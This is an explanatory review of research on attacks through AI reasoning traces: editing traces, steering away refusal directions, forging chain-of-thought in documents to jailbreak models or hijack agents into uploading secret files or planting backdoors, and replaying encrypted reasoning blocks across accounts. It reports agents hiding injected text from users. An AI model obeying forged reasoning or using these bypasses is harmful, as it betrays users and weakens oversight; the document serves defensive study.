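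Some edits inserted false reasoning steps or invented mathematical facts. Others inserted a paragraph from Wikipedia, or enough random characters to make a step unreadable. Most of the models recovered nearly every time from every kind of edit. The two strongest models kept more than 99% accuracy even after five false steps with reasoning in between. The smallest model did worst.

On these problems, convincing false steps did little more damage than the random characters used as an opaque baseline, so being able to write readable text gave an attacker almost no advantage. False steps may do more harm on harder problems, since the researchers used only ones that all nine models could solve. On Hao and colleagues' lists, by contrast, readable text let the researchers choose which item would disappear. A model can check a false equation against the rest of the problem, but it can't use calculation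 to restore a missing list item such as Einstein.

Models often recovered by writing something like "wait" and reconsidering. In ordinary traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. This share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Rewording the trace instead lowered the share to about 7% and reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit. The rewording kept the meaning, so a person checking the trace for false statements would find none. But it changed all the text up to the chosen point, while the other edits changed a single step, so the amount of altered text may explain some of the difference.

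An attacker can also do harm without changing the answer. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made the rest of the reasoning more than three times as long on average, which increases the cost of running the model.

### Refusal in both text and activations

Safety training pushes a model towards refusing harmful requests, but the model can't check a refusal as it can check a sum. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) examined how much the reasoning trace affects the decision to refuse in four open models. For each of 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and others borderline, they generated five traces and then five answers from each trace. Answers from the same trace agreed far more closely than answers from different traces. If the models had decided before they began to reason, answers would have varied as much within a trace as between traces.

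For some requests to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence of the trace nearly determined whether the model complied. In one example, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers chose requests where the trace mattered most, so most requests will be less sensitive. Still, the example shows that an attacker can't always predict an edit's effect by reading it and may have to try several.

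Yamaguchi and colleagues also removed the refusal direction from the models' activations. All four models then complied with harmful requests more often, but the method was less reliable than on models that don't reason first. It also typically reduced the models' performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30%.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied how the trace contributes to this resistance, using the same small DeepSeek model and 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. They found the refusal direction by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, used it to steer the model away from refusal, and varied what happened to the trace.

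| Activations | Reasoning trace | Requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Steered | Original | 39% |
| Steered | Removed | 70% |
| Steered | Written under steering | 94% |
| Unchanged | Written under steering | 48% |

For both the 94% and 48% figures, the researchers used traces that the model wrote while they were steering it. They got 94% when they kept steering the model as it answered, and 48% when they gave it the same kind of trace without changing its activations. The 48% is a share of the 100 requests, although the paper's summary describes it as a share "of this effect". The trace alone retains about half of the effect.

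Written reasoning made this model harder to steer through its activations because the original trace contained arguments for refusing. When the model writes its answer, it computes new activations from that trace, and these can restore some of what the steering removes. If the model writes its reasoning under steering, each altered sentence becomes input for the next, and the trace supports compliance. Yang and colleagues noticed that the original traces discussed ethical objections at length and the steered ones left them out. They did not check this across all the requests or test whether deleting the objections would be enough to make the model comply.

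Altering the trace and steering the activations also seem to reinforce each other. Doing both succeeded on 94% of requests. Steering with the original trace and using the altered trace alone would together account for only 87%, even if they had succeeded on entirely different requests. This gap is small enough that judging errors might explain it, since the automatic judge of refusals agreed with human labels on just 86% of 50 test replies. The larger differences in the table are harder to attribute to such errors.

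Two missing comparisons matter more. Yang and colleagues did not report how often the model complied with its trace removed and its activations unchanged, so part of the 70% may come from removing the trace rather than from steering. They also didn't test a trace with its words scrambled, or one written for a different request. The 48% shows that the altered text produced the effect, but without such a baseline it doesn't show that the text's readable meaning mattered.

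The 48% result suggests that services that accept supplied reasoning are at risk even if they give no access to activations. Someone could steer a copy of an open model, save the trace as plain text and submit it to such a service. The study used the same model throughout, so it is unclear how well a trace from one model would work on another.

Yang and colleagues suggest a defence that looks for signs of refusal in the activations and suppresses the trace when it finds them. That would stop an attacker from using the trace to override the refusal. But in their experiment, steering the activations succeeded on 70% of requests without a trace and 39% with the original trace, so the defence could help an attacker who can change the model's activations.

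## Forged reasoning in messages and documents

Most attackers can't edit a model's reasoning trace, but they can write text that resembles the model's own reasoning and put it in a message to the model or on a web page the model will read. This attack, called chain-of-thought forgery, is a type of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will process.

### One stream of text

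A chat program displays separate messages, but the model behind it receives one continuous text. Software divides this text with role tags, short markers that identify the source of each passage. Developers train models to give each source a different authority:

- System text holds the operator's standing instructions, which outrank the user's.
- User text holds requests, which the model should normally carry out.
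- Tool text holds web pages, files and the output of programs. The model should use it as information and never obey it.
- Reasoning text is the model's own working, and the model should act on its conclusions.
- Assistant text holds the replies that the model has already given.

An attacker normally can't insert a genuine tag, because genuine tags contain special tokens that only the software can add. If someone types the same characters into a message, the software breaks them up into ordinary text. So a model could identify the source of any passage by finding the last special token before it and reading the role named there. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a network with only two layers can follow this rule.

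Models don't reliably learn the rule because their training data rarely requires it. Text with a user tag ordinarily looks like a request, and text with a reasoning tag looks like reasoning, so a model that goes by style identifies the source correctly nearly every time. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses the term role confusion for cases where style and tag disagree and the model attributes the text to the source it sounds like, giving it that source's authority. Reasoning is a valuable role for an attacker to imitate because models tend to accept conclusions already in their reasoning trace, since reasoning would be useless if they reopened every one.

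### Six models and 313 harmful requests

Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models: the two open gpt-oss models, o4-mini, and three sizes of GPT-5. They took 313 harmful requests from a standard collection. For each request, another model wrote a passage in the target's reasoning style, concluding that the target should comply. They sent each request and its passage in a single user message and didn't revise passages that failed.

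Without forged reasoning, the models complied with 0–4% of the requests. With it, they complied with about 60% on average. The gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and the GPT-5 models, which have additional safeguards, complied with 17–52%.

Three models from Chinese developers also complied often: GLM-4.6 with 92% of the requests, Kimi-K2-Instruct with 84% and MiniMax-M2 with 74%. These rates are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often the same models comply without a forgery. Kimi-K2-Instruct also fits the theory poorly. It answers without first writing a reasoning trace, so it is hard to argue that it mistook the forged passage for part of one.

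A second test used agents, which are models that can run commands on a computer. Each agent had access to a file of secrets and had to summarise a Wikipedia page in which the researchers had hidden an instruction to upload the file. They ran 100 trials with the instruction alone and 100 with forged reasoning added. With the instruction alone, gpt-oss-20b attempted the upload in 26% of trials and the other models in 0–2%. With forged reasoning, every model attempted it in 56–70% of trials. The forged reasoning gave an argument for uploading the file in a familiar style, so either or both could have caused the increase.

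### Style and argument

Two controls on the harmful requests separate these influences. In one, the researchers replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones that made permission depend on irrelevant facts, such as the user's clothing. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the plausible ones. If the models had judged the passage as a stranger's argument, the absurd versions should have succeeded much less often.

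For the other control, a model reworded each forged passage in ordinary prose but kept its argument, so a person would learn the same thing from either version. Average success fell from 61% to 10%, with a sharp drop on all six models.

Rewording the passages is a good baseline because it keeps the meaning and changes the style. But the instructions for rewording also asked for less repetition, and that may have weakened the passages instead of the change in style. All the forged passages, absurd or not, also ended by approving the request. Testing a passage in the right style that reached no conclusion would show whether style weakens refusals by itself or only adds force to a conclusion.

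Ye and colleagues also changed one aspect of style at a time. Turning fragmentary sentences into standard prose cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 26%. Replacing a single common two-word phrase cut it to 42%, and replacing the five most typical phrases had no further effect. Changing the pronouns lowered it only to 58%. They attribute these figures to gpt-oss-20b alone, but that model complied with more than 80% of requests in the main test, and 61% is the average for all six models. The ranking of the features is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

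### Role probes

To test whether the models treated forged text as reasoning, Ye and colleagues built role probes, small classifiers that use the activations at each token to estimate which role the model assigns to it. They trained the probes on neutral passages from the web, making five copies of each passage and putting one inside each role's tags. Because the copies had identical words, only the tags could account for differences in the activations. A probe trained on real conversations could have learned to recognise the style of each role rather than the effect of the tags.

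Let h be the list of activations at a token. The probe computes one weighted sum for each role r:

s_r = w_r · h + b_r

It then converts the five sums into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(r | h) = exp(s_r) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The researchers call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", from "chain of thought".

The researchers applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, while the user's messages scored 3% and the model's replies 5%, so the probe works on real dialogue even though it was trained only on neutral text. When the researchers deleted all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%, which means that style alone moved the activations about as far in the probe's "reasoning" direction as style and tags together. Genuine tags had almost no effect when they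 contradicted the style. When the researchers tagged the whole conversation as the user's, the reasoning again scored 85%, and the probability of the user role was only 2%.

These readings come from one conversation and one model. A larger test put users' messages inside tool tags in 200 conversations and on four models. The probe's probability for the user role fell only from 84–100% to 76–88%, while its probability for the tool role rose to 9–20%. The paper concludes that the boundary between roles doesn't exist inside the models, which is too strong, since the tags had a small effect. A model could also record the true tag along another direction that the probe doesn't measure. The larger test didn't cover reasoning text, and in a longer write-up for general readers, Ye and colleagues say that few models separate reasoning from other roles as cleanly as gpt-oss-20b does.

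On the harmful requests, forged passages had an average CoTness of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the reworded passages. Attempts with the lowest CoTness succeeded 9% of the time, and those with the highest succeeded 90% of the time. However, half of these attempts used reworded passages, which scored low and usually failed, so the trend may mostly repeat the earlier result.

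A set of 1,000 trials without forged reasoning provides better evidence that the probes measure something important. The researchers placed one malicious instruction in 212 textual frames, some of which claimed that it came from the user. The attack's success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the probability that the probes assigned to the user role increased. This relationship held after the researchers controlled for the role that each frame claimed.

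### 1,200 runs with two open models

*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) tested forged reasoning on agents that used two newer open models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2. Each agent had to summarise a business document. Hidden text in the document was meant to make the agent either open a connection that would let an outsider read secret files or add a backdoor to shared code.

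The hidden text was either reasoning that the target model had written about the malicious task, reasoning that the other model had written about it, or ordinary instructions. The researchers tested each kind of text with and without typed thinking tags around it, 50 times per combination. They read every transcript and counted a success only if the agent finished the whole malicious task.

| Target and hidden text | Connection, tags | Connection, no tags | Backdoor, tags | Backdoor, no tags |
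|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, own reasoning | 42% | 8% | 50% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, GLM's reasoning | 20% | 6% | 14% | 2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, ordinary instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, own reasoning | 16% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, MiniMax's reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, ordinary instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary instructions failed in all 400 runs. MiniMax-M2.5's own reasoning succeeded in 46 of 100 runs with tags and 9 of 100 without them. GLM-5.2 was much harder to attack. Its own reasoning succeeded in 8 of 100 runs with tags.

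Style may explain only part of the advantage of a model's own reasoning. Illendula and colleagues point out that the text also contained the model's own plan for the task, and a model may more readily follow a plan it would have made itself. Rewriting each plan in the other model's style would separate the two effects.

The researchers also recorded whether the agent's final answer mentioned the hidden text. When the text was ordinary instructions, the agents told the user about it in 82–100% of runs, depending on the combination. When it was the target's own reasoning with tags, MiniMax-M2.5 told the user in about 30% of runs. GLM-5.2 did so in 10% of runs on the backdoor task and never on the connection task.

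Illendula and colleagues conclude that thinking tags suppress disclosure, but their figures support this only for text in MiniMax's style. In the most striking case, adding tags to that text raised GLM-5.2's silence on the connection task from 22% to 92%. With text in GLM's style, tags made almost no difference to GLM-5.2, and MiniMax-M2.5 became slightly more likely to tell the user. Silence is also different from obedience. GLM-5.2 rarely mentioned its own forged reasoning but rarely acted on it either, so it may just have skipped over the text. (Several of the published percentages are odd numbers, which 50 runs can't produce, so the count must leave out some runs.)

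### Genuine tags and typed tags

Ye and colleagues found that style outweighs tags, while Illendula and colleagues found that tags multiplied attack success on MiniMax-M2.5 by five. These findings are compatible because the studies tested different kinds of tags. Ye and colleagues changed the genuine tags that software places around a passage, while Illendula and colleagues changed tags that an attacker types inside a document. The whole document still reached the model as tool output. A typed tag is a forged cue, like an imitated style, and in both studies the genuine tag failed to protect the model.

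Typed thinking tags also didn't replace the style of the model's reasoning. On MiniMax-M2.5, ordinary instructions inside tags succeeded in 0 of 100 runs, while the model's own reasoning succeeded in 9 without tags and 46 with them. It is uncertain whether the software running the model broke up typed tags. If it didn't, the attacker's tags reached the model as genuine ones. Ye and colleagues used no typed thinking tags in their forged reasoning, so their results don't show whether tags would have raised success.

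Models also differ in how much they rely on each cue. In a separate experiment with 6,000 runs, Illendula and colleagues used short, generic forged thoughts to try to extract customer records from three other models. Typed tags raised success from 3.8% to 13.4% on GLM-5.3-Flash and from 9.8% to 13.5% on Qwen3.8-27B. On Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the tags made no clear difference (10.6% with them, 11.8% without).

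Edelman and colleagues tested the two cues separately by showing models a conversation and asking whether a certain passage came from a tool. Some conversations contained passages whose content suggested the wrong source, and others contained random web text between imitation markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely made mistakes with misleading content but often did with imitation markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content.

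Safety training could produce such differences. A model might identify the source of a text by its style, by anything that looks like a marker, or by genuine markers only. All three rules give the right answer in ordinary conversations. If a developer trains the model on forgeries that imitate only style, the model has to stop relying on style, but it can start relying on anything that looks like a marker.

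Edelman and colleagues trained a very small network against forged content. It then resisted such content but was fooled by imitation markers that it had previously ignored. They repeated the experiment on Qwen3.5-27B, which both kinds of forgery had fooled completely. Training against forged content protected it from new forgeries of that kind, but not from imitations of the model's own markers. Training against imitation markers gave no protection from forged content.

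### Would hiding the traces help?

An attacker who can read a model's reasoning has an advantage. Among attacks with tags, those using MiniMax-M2.5's own reasoning succeeded against that model nearly three times as often as those using GLM's reasoning, although the plans in the text may explain part of the gap.

A public competition offers weaker evidence. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to hijack 13 models through material the models read. Fake reasoning had the highest success rate of 27 strategies, at 4.3%, compared with about 3.2% for all attempts. But the next two strategies reached 4.1% and 4.0%, and a typical attempt combined about four strategies, so this is weak evidence that fake reasoning works best. When the organisers repeated successful attacks on other models, fake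 reasoning worked 27% of the time and the best strategies about 30%. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that fake reasoning transfers less well because models expect different reasoning formats.

The organisers had also switched off reasoning in most of the models, so those models wrote no trace of their own that they could confuse with the forgery. Kimi-K2-Instruct wrote none either. Text that sounds like reasoning may therefore influence a model even when the model isn't reasoning, perhaps because the text presents a decision as already made.

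Hiding reasoning traces wouldn't keep their style secret for long. OpenAI doesn't show users o4-mini's raw reasoning, yet forgeries succeeded on it more than 80% of the time, as they did on the open gpt-oss models. Ye and colleagues collected samples of hidden reasoning from fragments that appeared in visible answers. They also found that several model families reason in such similar styles that one set of samples works for most models. A developer that releases an open model may also reveal the reasoning style of its closed ones.

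Other researchers have found more ways around hidden traces. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes models that reconstruct detailed reasoning from a target model's answers, with or without its published summaries. The reconstructions overlapped heavily with the real traces where those were available for comparison. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) uses hidden reasoning extracted from frontier models to compare the models' styles of expression.

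A model's reasoning style is difficult to protect from imitation because it is much the same in every trace. A few leaked samples may be enough to copy it, and the developer can't change it without retraining the model. Preventing imitation is therefore a weak reason to hide or encrypt traces, though providers have other reasons. Hiding traces also stops users and outside researchers from monitoring the reasoning.

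The attack probably doesn't require a trace that people can understand. Absurd arguments worked about as well as sensible ones, and clear rewordings mostly failed. If a model reasoned in a written shorthand that nobody could interpret, an attacker might still be able to copy its typical patterns into a document. The attacker benefits mainly because the trace is the same kind of text as the documents the model reads.

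### Defences and newer models

Ye and colleagues' write-up, last updated in June 2026, reports that the leading closed models can now mostly resist forged reasoning. They seem to do this by checking whether the reasoning sounds like their own, rather than by attending to the tags. Ye and colleagues think this could backfire. If a model can't distinguish forged reasoning from its own, it has to discount both, so its genuine trace has less influence on what it does and is less useful to a monitor. They haven't measured this effect. But Napa and colleagues found that open models are poor at detecting edits to their own reasoning, which gives reason to doubt that models can discount only the forged reasoning.

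Recent models remain vulnerable to other forged roles. Edelman and colleagues placed fake user messages with imitation markers in the output of tools that agents used for office tasks. They compared how often a model carried out a malicious task when a fake message requested it with how often it did so when the real user requested it.

| Model | Real user asked | Fake user message | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
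| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

The attacker in this test could insert any characters, which many real tools would prevent. The attack still worked on GPT-5.4 with the benchmark's usual output format, but not on Claude Opus 5. With another common format, it worked on both models at more than 80% of the rate for real users.

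The simplest defence against forged reasoning is to delete typed thinking tags from everything the model reads. On MiniMax-M2.5, this would have prevented about four fifths of the successful attacks that used the model's own reasoning, but on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next it would have prevented none.

Illendula and colleagues call tag stripping unreliable and warn that it may move leaks of private data from the answer into the trace, where a filter that checks only answers would miss them. Judging by their percentages, this happened on Qwen3.8-27B, where the number of leaks that appeared only in the trace rose from about 18 with tags to 33 without. It didn't happen on GLM-5.3-Flash, where that number fell from about 19 to 11, although its share of all leaks rose. Stripping tags takes little effort and is worth doing, but it can't be the only protection.

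Illendula and colleagues also propose a filter that flags incoming text if it resembles the deployed model's reasoning. Attackers could try to evade it by rewording their forgeries. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) studies forged reasoning in an agent's stored memory, and reports that an existing detector blocked every basic forgery but did almost nothing against reworded ones. On GPT-4o, the reworded forgeries succeeded nearly every time, with or without the detector. By contrast, rewording made most of Ye and colleagues' forgeries fail, so matching the model's exact style must matter more in some settings than in others. An agent may be more likely to accept a plainly worded note found in its own memory.

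The defence in *Proof-of-Execution Memory* checks what the agent did, not the style of the text. It reduced attack success to 0% on all three models tested. This suits forgeries that misreport past actions. How it would help against a forged passage that only argues that a request is acceptable is less clear, since there may be no past action to check.

Role probes could also detect forged messages. The software that runs a model has a record of every token's true source, so it can raise an alarm when a probe indicates that the model is treating part of a web page as something else. Edelman and colleagues trained probes on made-up conversations filled with random tokens. The probes separated clean tool output from fake user messages almost perfectly, even with the false-alarm rate held below 1%. Asking the model who wrote each passage also worked until the attacker added an instruction to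 give the wrong answer. One model then identified almost none of the fake messages, and another identified only a quarter.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, got weaker results from probes based on the original design. The probes measured how strongly hidden instructions registered as system text in two open models. A randomly chosen successful attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless text about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When failed attacks were included, the figures were 71% and 77%. A method that tracks whether the model's attention has moved away from the user's instruction did better on successful attacks, at 95% and 89%. Neither study tested its probes on forged reasoning, and such a probe would need a model that represents reasoning as distinctly as gpt-oss-20b does.

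More ambitious proposals change the model itself, for example by marking every token with its role or by feeding each role through a separate stream. Edelman and colleagues note that such designs have improved resistance to prompt injection, but that their inventors didn't test them against imitation markers. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that no defence working entirely inside a shared representation can guarantee that planted text won't take control. It recommends combining several imperfect defences and limiting the damage that a hijacked model can do. An agent that only has to summarise a document doesn't need permission to open network connections or change shared code. Without those permissions, both of the attacks on MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2 would have failed, even if the forged reasoning had deceived the models.

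## Reasoning that providers hide and sign

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send developers a model's genuine reasoning trace in encrypted form, and the developer's software returns it with the next request. The encryption and an attached tag are meant to stop outsiders from reading or altering the trace, respectively. Until mid-2026, neither reliably stopped people from submitting an unaltered trace in a conversation where it didn't belong.

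### Why developers hold text they can't read

Suppose a travel app asks a model to check a flight and book a taxi if the flight is late. The model reasons about the request, asks the app to look up the flight, and stops. The app then sends the flight's status in a new request. A stateless service keeps nothing between requests, so the app must resend the whole conversation each time. If the reasoning is missing, the model must continue without the thinking that led it to ask about the flight. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* calls the encrypted reasoning a "save state" that lets the model resume where it paused.

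Providers could store the reasoning themselves, and OpenAI offers this option. A developer can refer to a stored response by its identifier, or turn storage off and send the encrypted reasoning back with later requests. Customers with zero data retention must send it back, because OpenAI doesn't store their responses.

Providers hide reasoning traces for two main reasons, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026). Competitors could train their own models on the traces, a practice called distillation, and the traces may contain sensitive or harmful material that the model leaves out of its answer.

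The three companies describe similar arrangements. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a signature field that holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. No setting lets the developer read more than a summary, which a different model writes, and newer Claude models omit the summary unless the developer requests it. When Claude uses a tool, the app must return the reasoning block complete and unmodified, and Anthropic uses the signature to verify that Claude produced it. OpenAI also returns reasoning that developers can't read, with a summary on request. Google's *Thought signatures* tells developers to return each signature unchanged, and Gemini 3 models reject a request during tool use if a required signature is missing.

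### How authenticated encryption works

None of the providers had published the details of its cryptography by July 2026. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, inferred from outside that OpenAI and Anthropic use authenticated encryption. The blocks look random, they grow when the model reasons for longer, and the services reject them if anyone changes the protected parts. In outline, such a scheme works like this:

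1. The provider holds a secret key K. For each trace it also picks a fresh number, called a nonce, so that encrypting the same text twice gives different results.
2. It uses the key and the nonce to turn the trace into a ciphertext c, which looks like random data to anyone without the key.
3. It computes an authentication tag t from the key and the ciphertext. Writing T for this calculation and leaving out the nonce, t = T(K, c).
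4. The developer receives c and t and later sends both back.
5. The provider computes T(K, c) again from the ciphertext it has just received. If the result differs from t, it rejects the block. If the two match, it decrypts the trace and gives it to the model.

Someone who changes the ciphertext needs a new tag to match, and only a holder of the key can compute one. With a tag of 128 bits, a common length, a random guess has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right. (Anthropic's term "signature" is loose. Anyone can check a true digital signature with a public key, but Green found no sign of one in the blocks.)

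Encryption hides what a trace contains but not how long it is. Green tested whether length alone could reveal a secret that a model was told never to disclose. When the amount of reasoning depended on the secret, the size of the encrypted block revealed the secret one bit at a time. The response time, which an ordinary chat user can measure, also revealed it. Better encryption wouldn't fix this, because the leak comes from how much the model reasons.

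### A genuine block in the wrong place

Suppose Ana's app receives a block from model A in the third turn of a conversation about her taxes. Ben obtains the block and submits it to model B in the first turn of a conversation about gardening. The provider computes T(K, c) and gets t, because neither the key nor the ciphertext has changed. The tag proves that the provider's system made the block and that nobody has altered it, but it doesn't tie the block to Ana, her conversation, model A or the third turn.

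The provider can include those facts when it computes the tag:

t = T(K, a, m, h, c)

Here a is the account, m is the model, and h is a hash of everything that came before the block, including the operator's instructions, the list of tools and all earlier messages. A hash is a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if any part of the data does. When a block comes back, the provider takes a, m and h from the new request. Ben's request gives different values for all three, so the result no longer matches t.

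| What happens to Ana's block | Tag over the block alone | Tag over block and context |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes one character | Rejected | Rejected |
| Ben sends it from his account | Accepted | Rejected |
| Ana uses it in another conversation | Accepted | Rejected |
| Ana sends it to another model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Ana moves it to an earlier turn | Accepted | Rejected |
| Ana continues the original conversation | Accepted | Accepted |

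The hash covers both the conversation and the position, because a block that moves has different text before it. But it can't replace the account, because if Ana publishes her whole conversation, Ben can copy all of it and the hash will still match.

The formula above blocks every switch between models. A provider that wants to allow some switches and forbid others can instead use a label that names the model. Panfilov and colleagues report that some blocks already carry a header that can do this. A tag that covers the label proves which model wrote the trace, but the provider still needs a rule for which other models can use it.

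### Where the blocks worked

In May 2026, Green resent unaltered blocks to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both services accepted them out of order, in other sessions and from other accounts. OpenAI's blocks also worked across models, while Anthropic's did so less consistently. He concluded that each company probably used a single key for all its customers. If so, the secrecy of reasoning for customers with zero data retention would depend on the same rarely changed key as everyone else's.

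A service can accept a block without the model using it, and most of Green's replayed blocks had no visible effect. But in one test, a number from one account's reasoning appeared in an answer to another account, so the model must have read the block. Green had less success obtaining secrets that the original model was told to withhold. When he reported his findings, Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications, and OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce them.

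Panfilov and colleagues then tested blocks more systematically. In July 2026 they took six models from each of the three providers and recorded which could use reasoning from which others, covering 30 ordered pairs of different models per provider.

| Provider | Combinations in which one model used another's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25 of 30 |
| OpenAI | 15 of 30 |
| Google | 30 of 30 |

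All five of Anthropic's failures involved reasoning from Claude Fable 5, which no other Claude model could use. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models could use each other's reasoning and that of the older models, but the older models could use only their own. Anthropic and OpenAI had therefore restricted some transfers between models. Reasoning blocks also worked across sessions and users, and this portability let the researchers recover hidden reasoning and insert reasoning from elsewhere.

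The researchers had no original traces to compare with the recovered text, but they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens each provider reported. On 120 programming problems, the two matched closely in most cases. This makes large omissions or additions unlikely, but it doesn't show that every word was right.

An attacker can insert a block without being able to read it. The provider decrypts the block, and the model then has ordinary reasoning text that can change its answer, as edits to open models' traces do. Hiding a trace therefore stops attackers from reading it but can still let them move whole blocks, though they can't change a word inside them. The same would be true if the blocks held unreadable numbers. Some knowledge of the text still helps, because an attacker who has no idea what a block contains can't predict its effect.

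### Secrets in published transcripts

Researchers and programmers often publish records of an agent's work so that others can study or continue it. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these records from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered the text of 315,320 encrypted blocks. An automated judge searched the text and found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys (codes that give software access to a service). About 0.3% of the blocks contained private information, but 4.9% of the records had at least one such block.

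Some of the personal data belonged to invented people in benchmark tests, but the researchers also recovered names, addresses, 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys from real users. They say they deleted all of these after counting them.

These users had published text that they couldn't read. Someone could delete every password they found in a transcript and still leave copies in the encrypted blocks. Asking an agent to remove secrets can create new copies, because the model may list them in its reasoning while it works out what to delete. In one published record, GPT-5.2 Codex's reasoning listed API keys that had to be removed from a project before its release.

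Encryption wasn't the only problem, however, because most of the private information was also visible in the conversations. The recovered reasoning from genuine users contained 704 private items, counting some kinds of information that the two headline totals leave out, and only 64 of these were missing from the visible conversation. Those 64 are the clearest examples of harm from unreadable text, but they are also the hardest to verify because there is no visible copy to check them against. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that they came from the model's memory or that users had deleted them from the visible text. The researchers also expect private logs to contain more secrets than published ones, which is plausible but untested.

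Until a provider lets people inspect the blocks, the only safe way to clean a transcript is to delete them all. Panfilov and colleagues recommend doing this before publishing a transcript whenever the agent had access to private information.

### Fixes and what they cost

The simplest change would be to keep traces on the provider's servers and give developers only a random identifier. Nobody could then collect encrypted reasoning from a published transcript. But the provider would have to store far more data, and this design conflicts with zero data retention.

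A stateless service can instead bind each block to its context, using a tag like the one above, but many honest applications edit their own history. When a conversation grows too long for a model to read at once, software often replaces old messages with a summary, a step called compaction. Other programs add a temporary reminder or change the available tools partway through a task. All of these edits change the hash and invalidate the blocks that follow.

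Restricting blocks to the model that wrote them has a similar drawback. Developers switch to a cheaper model for easy steps, and some services switch automatically when a model refuses a request. If the new model can't use the earlier reasoning, it has to redo some of it or continue without it.

Panfilov and colleagues also propose revoking blocks that someone appears to be misusing, and training models to refuse to disclose hidden reasoning. A provider could avoid the problem by deleting the trace after each turn, but the model would lose continuity between turns. Otherwise, some risk remains however good the cryptography is, because the model has to read the decrypted trace and an attacker might get the model to reveal it. Binding also doesn't stop an attacker from imitating reasoning in ordinary text, which needs no tag.

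### What providers have changed

Panfilov and colleagues told the providers about their findings before publishing in August 2026, and later found that their attacks no longer worked. In June, OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, had no rules for binding reasoning to its context. The current version has them, and the other two providers now document similar restrictions.

| Bound to | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
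|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | Instructions, tools and all earlier messages, on newer models | No insertions or edits before the reasoning, from GPT-6.2 | Earlier turns, instructions and tools |
| Account | Same or linked account, for four newer models | Same organisation; also same end user from GPT-6.2, if the developer identifies users | Same project |
| Model | The same model and certain others, usually more capable ones | Same family, and no less capable | Compatible models |

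When a block fails a check, OpenAI and Google Cloud drop it and let the model answer anyway. Anthropic does the same when the account or model is wrong, but if the history has changed, it returns an error unless the developer has chosen to drop the block.

Anthropic introduced its history check gradually. According to its support article *Preserved thinking*, the check applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, but for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. The article justifies the check mainly as a defence against distillation, because altering earlier messages is a common way to extract reasoning. It gives privacy as one reason for tying blocks to accounts, since a leaked transcript should then reveal less.

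These rules give little protection to older transcripts. According to the developer documentation, also called *Preserved thinking*, every Claude model can still read reasoning from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those three lines. The account rule doesn't cover blocks from those models either. Other measures may explain why the researchers' attacks stopped working on them. For example, Anthropic mentions classifiers that detect distillation, and several newer models may refuse requests to reveal their reasoning. Google Cloud says its signatures never expire. Anyone who has published old transcripts therefore still has good reason to remove the reasoning blocks.

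OpenAI's check on end users compares identifiers that the developer supplies, and a block passes if the developer leaves them out of both requests. If an app serves thousands of people through one account, the check separates them only if the app identifies each one. The app also has to stop users from inserting blocks into the data it sends to the model, a risk that Green had pointed out.

Under OpenAI's rules, deleting a whole message doesn't by itself invalidate later reasoning, as long as the developer leaves the remaining messages unedited. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists a removed turn among the changes that cause an error on Claude models with the history check. OpenAI's looser rule makes long conversations easier to manage, but a reasoning trace can remain in the conversation without some of the messages that led to it.

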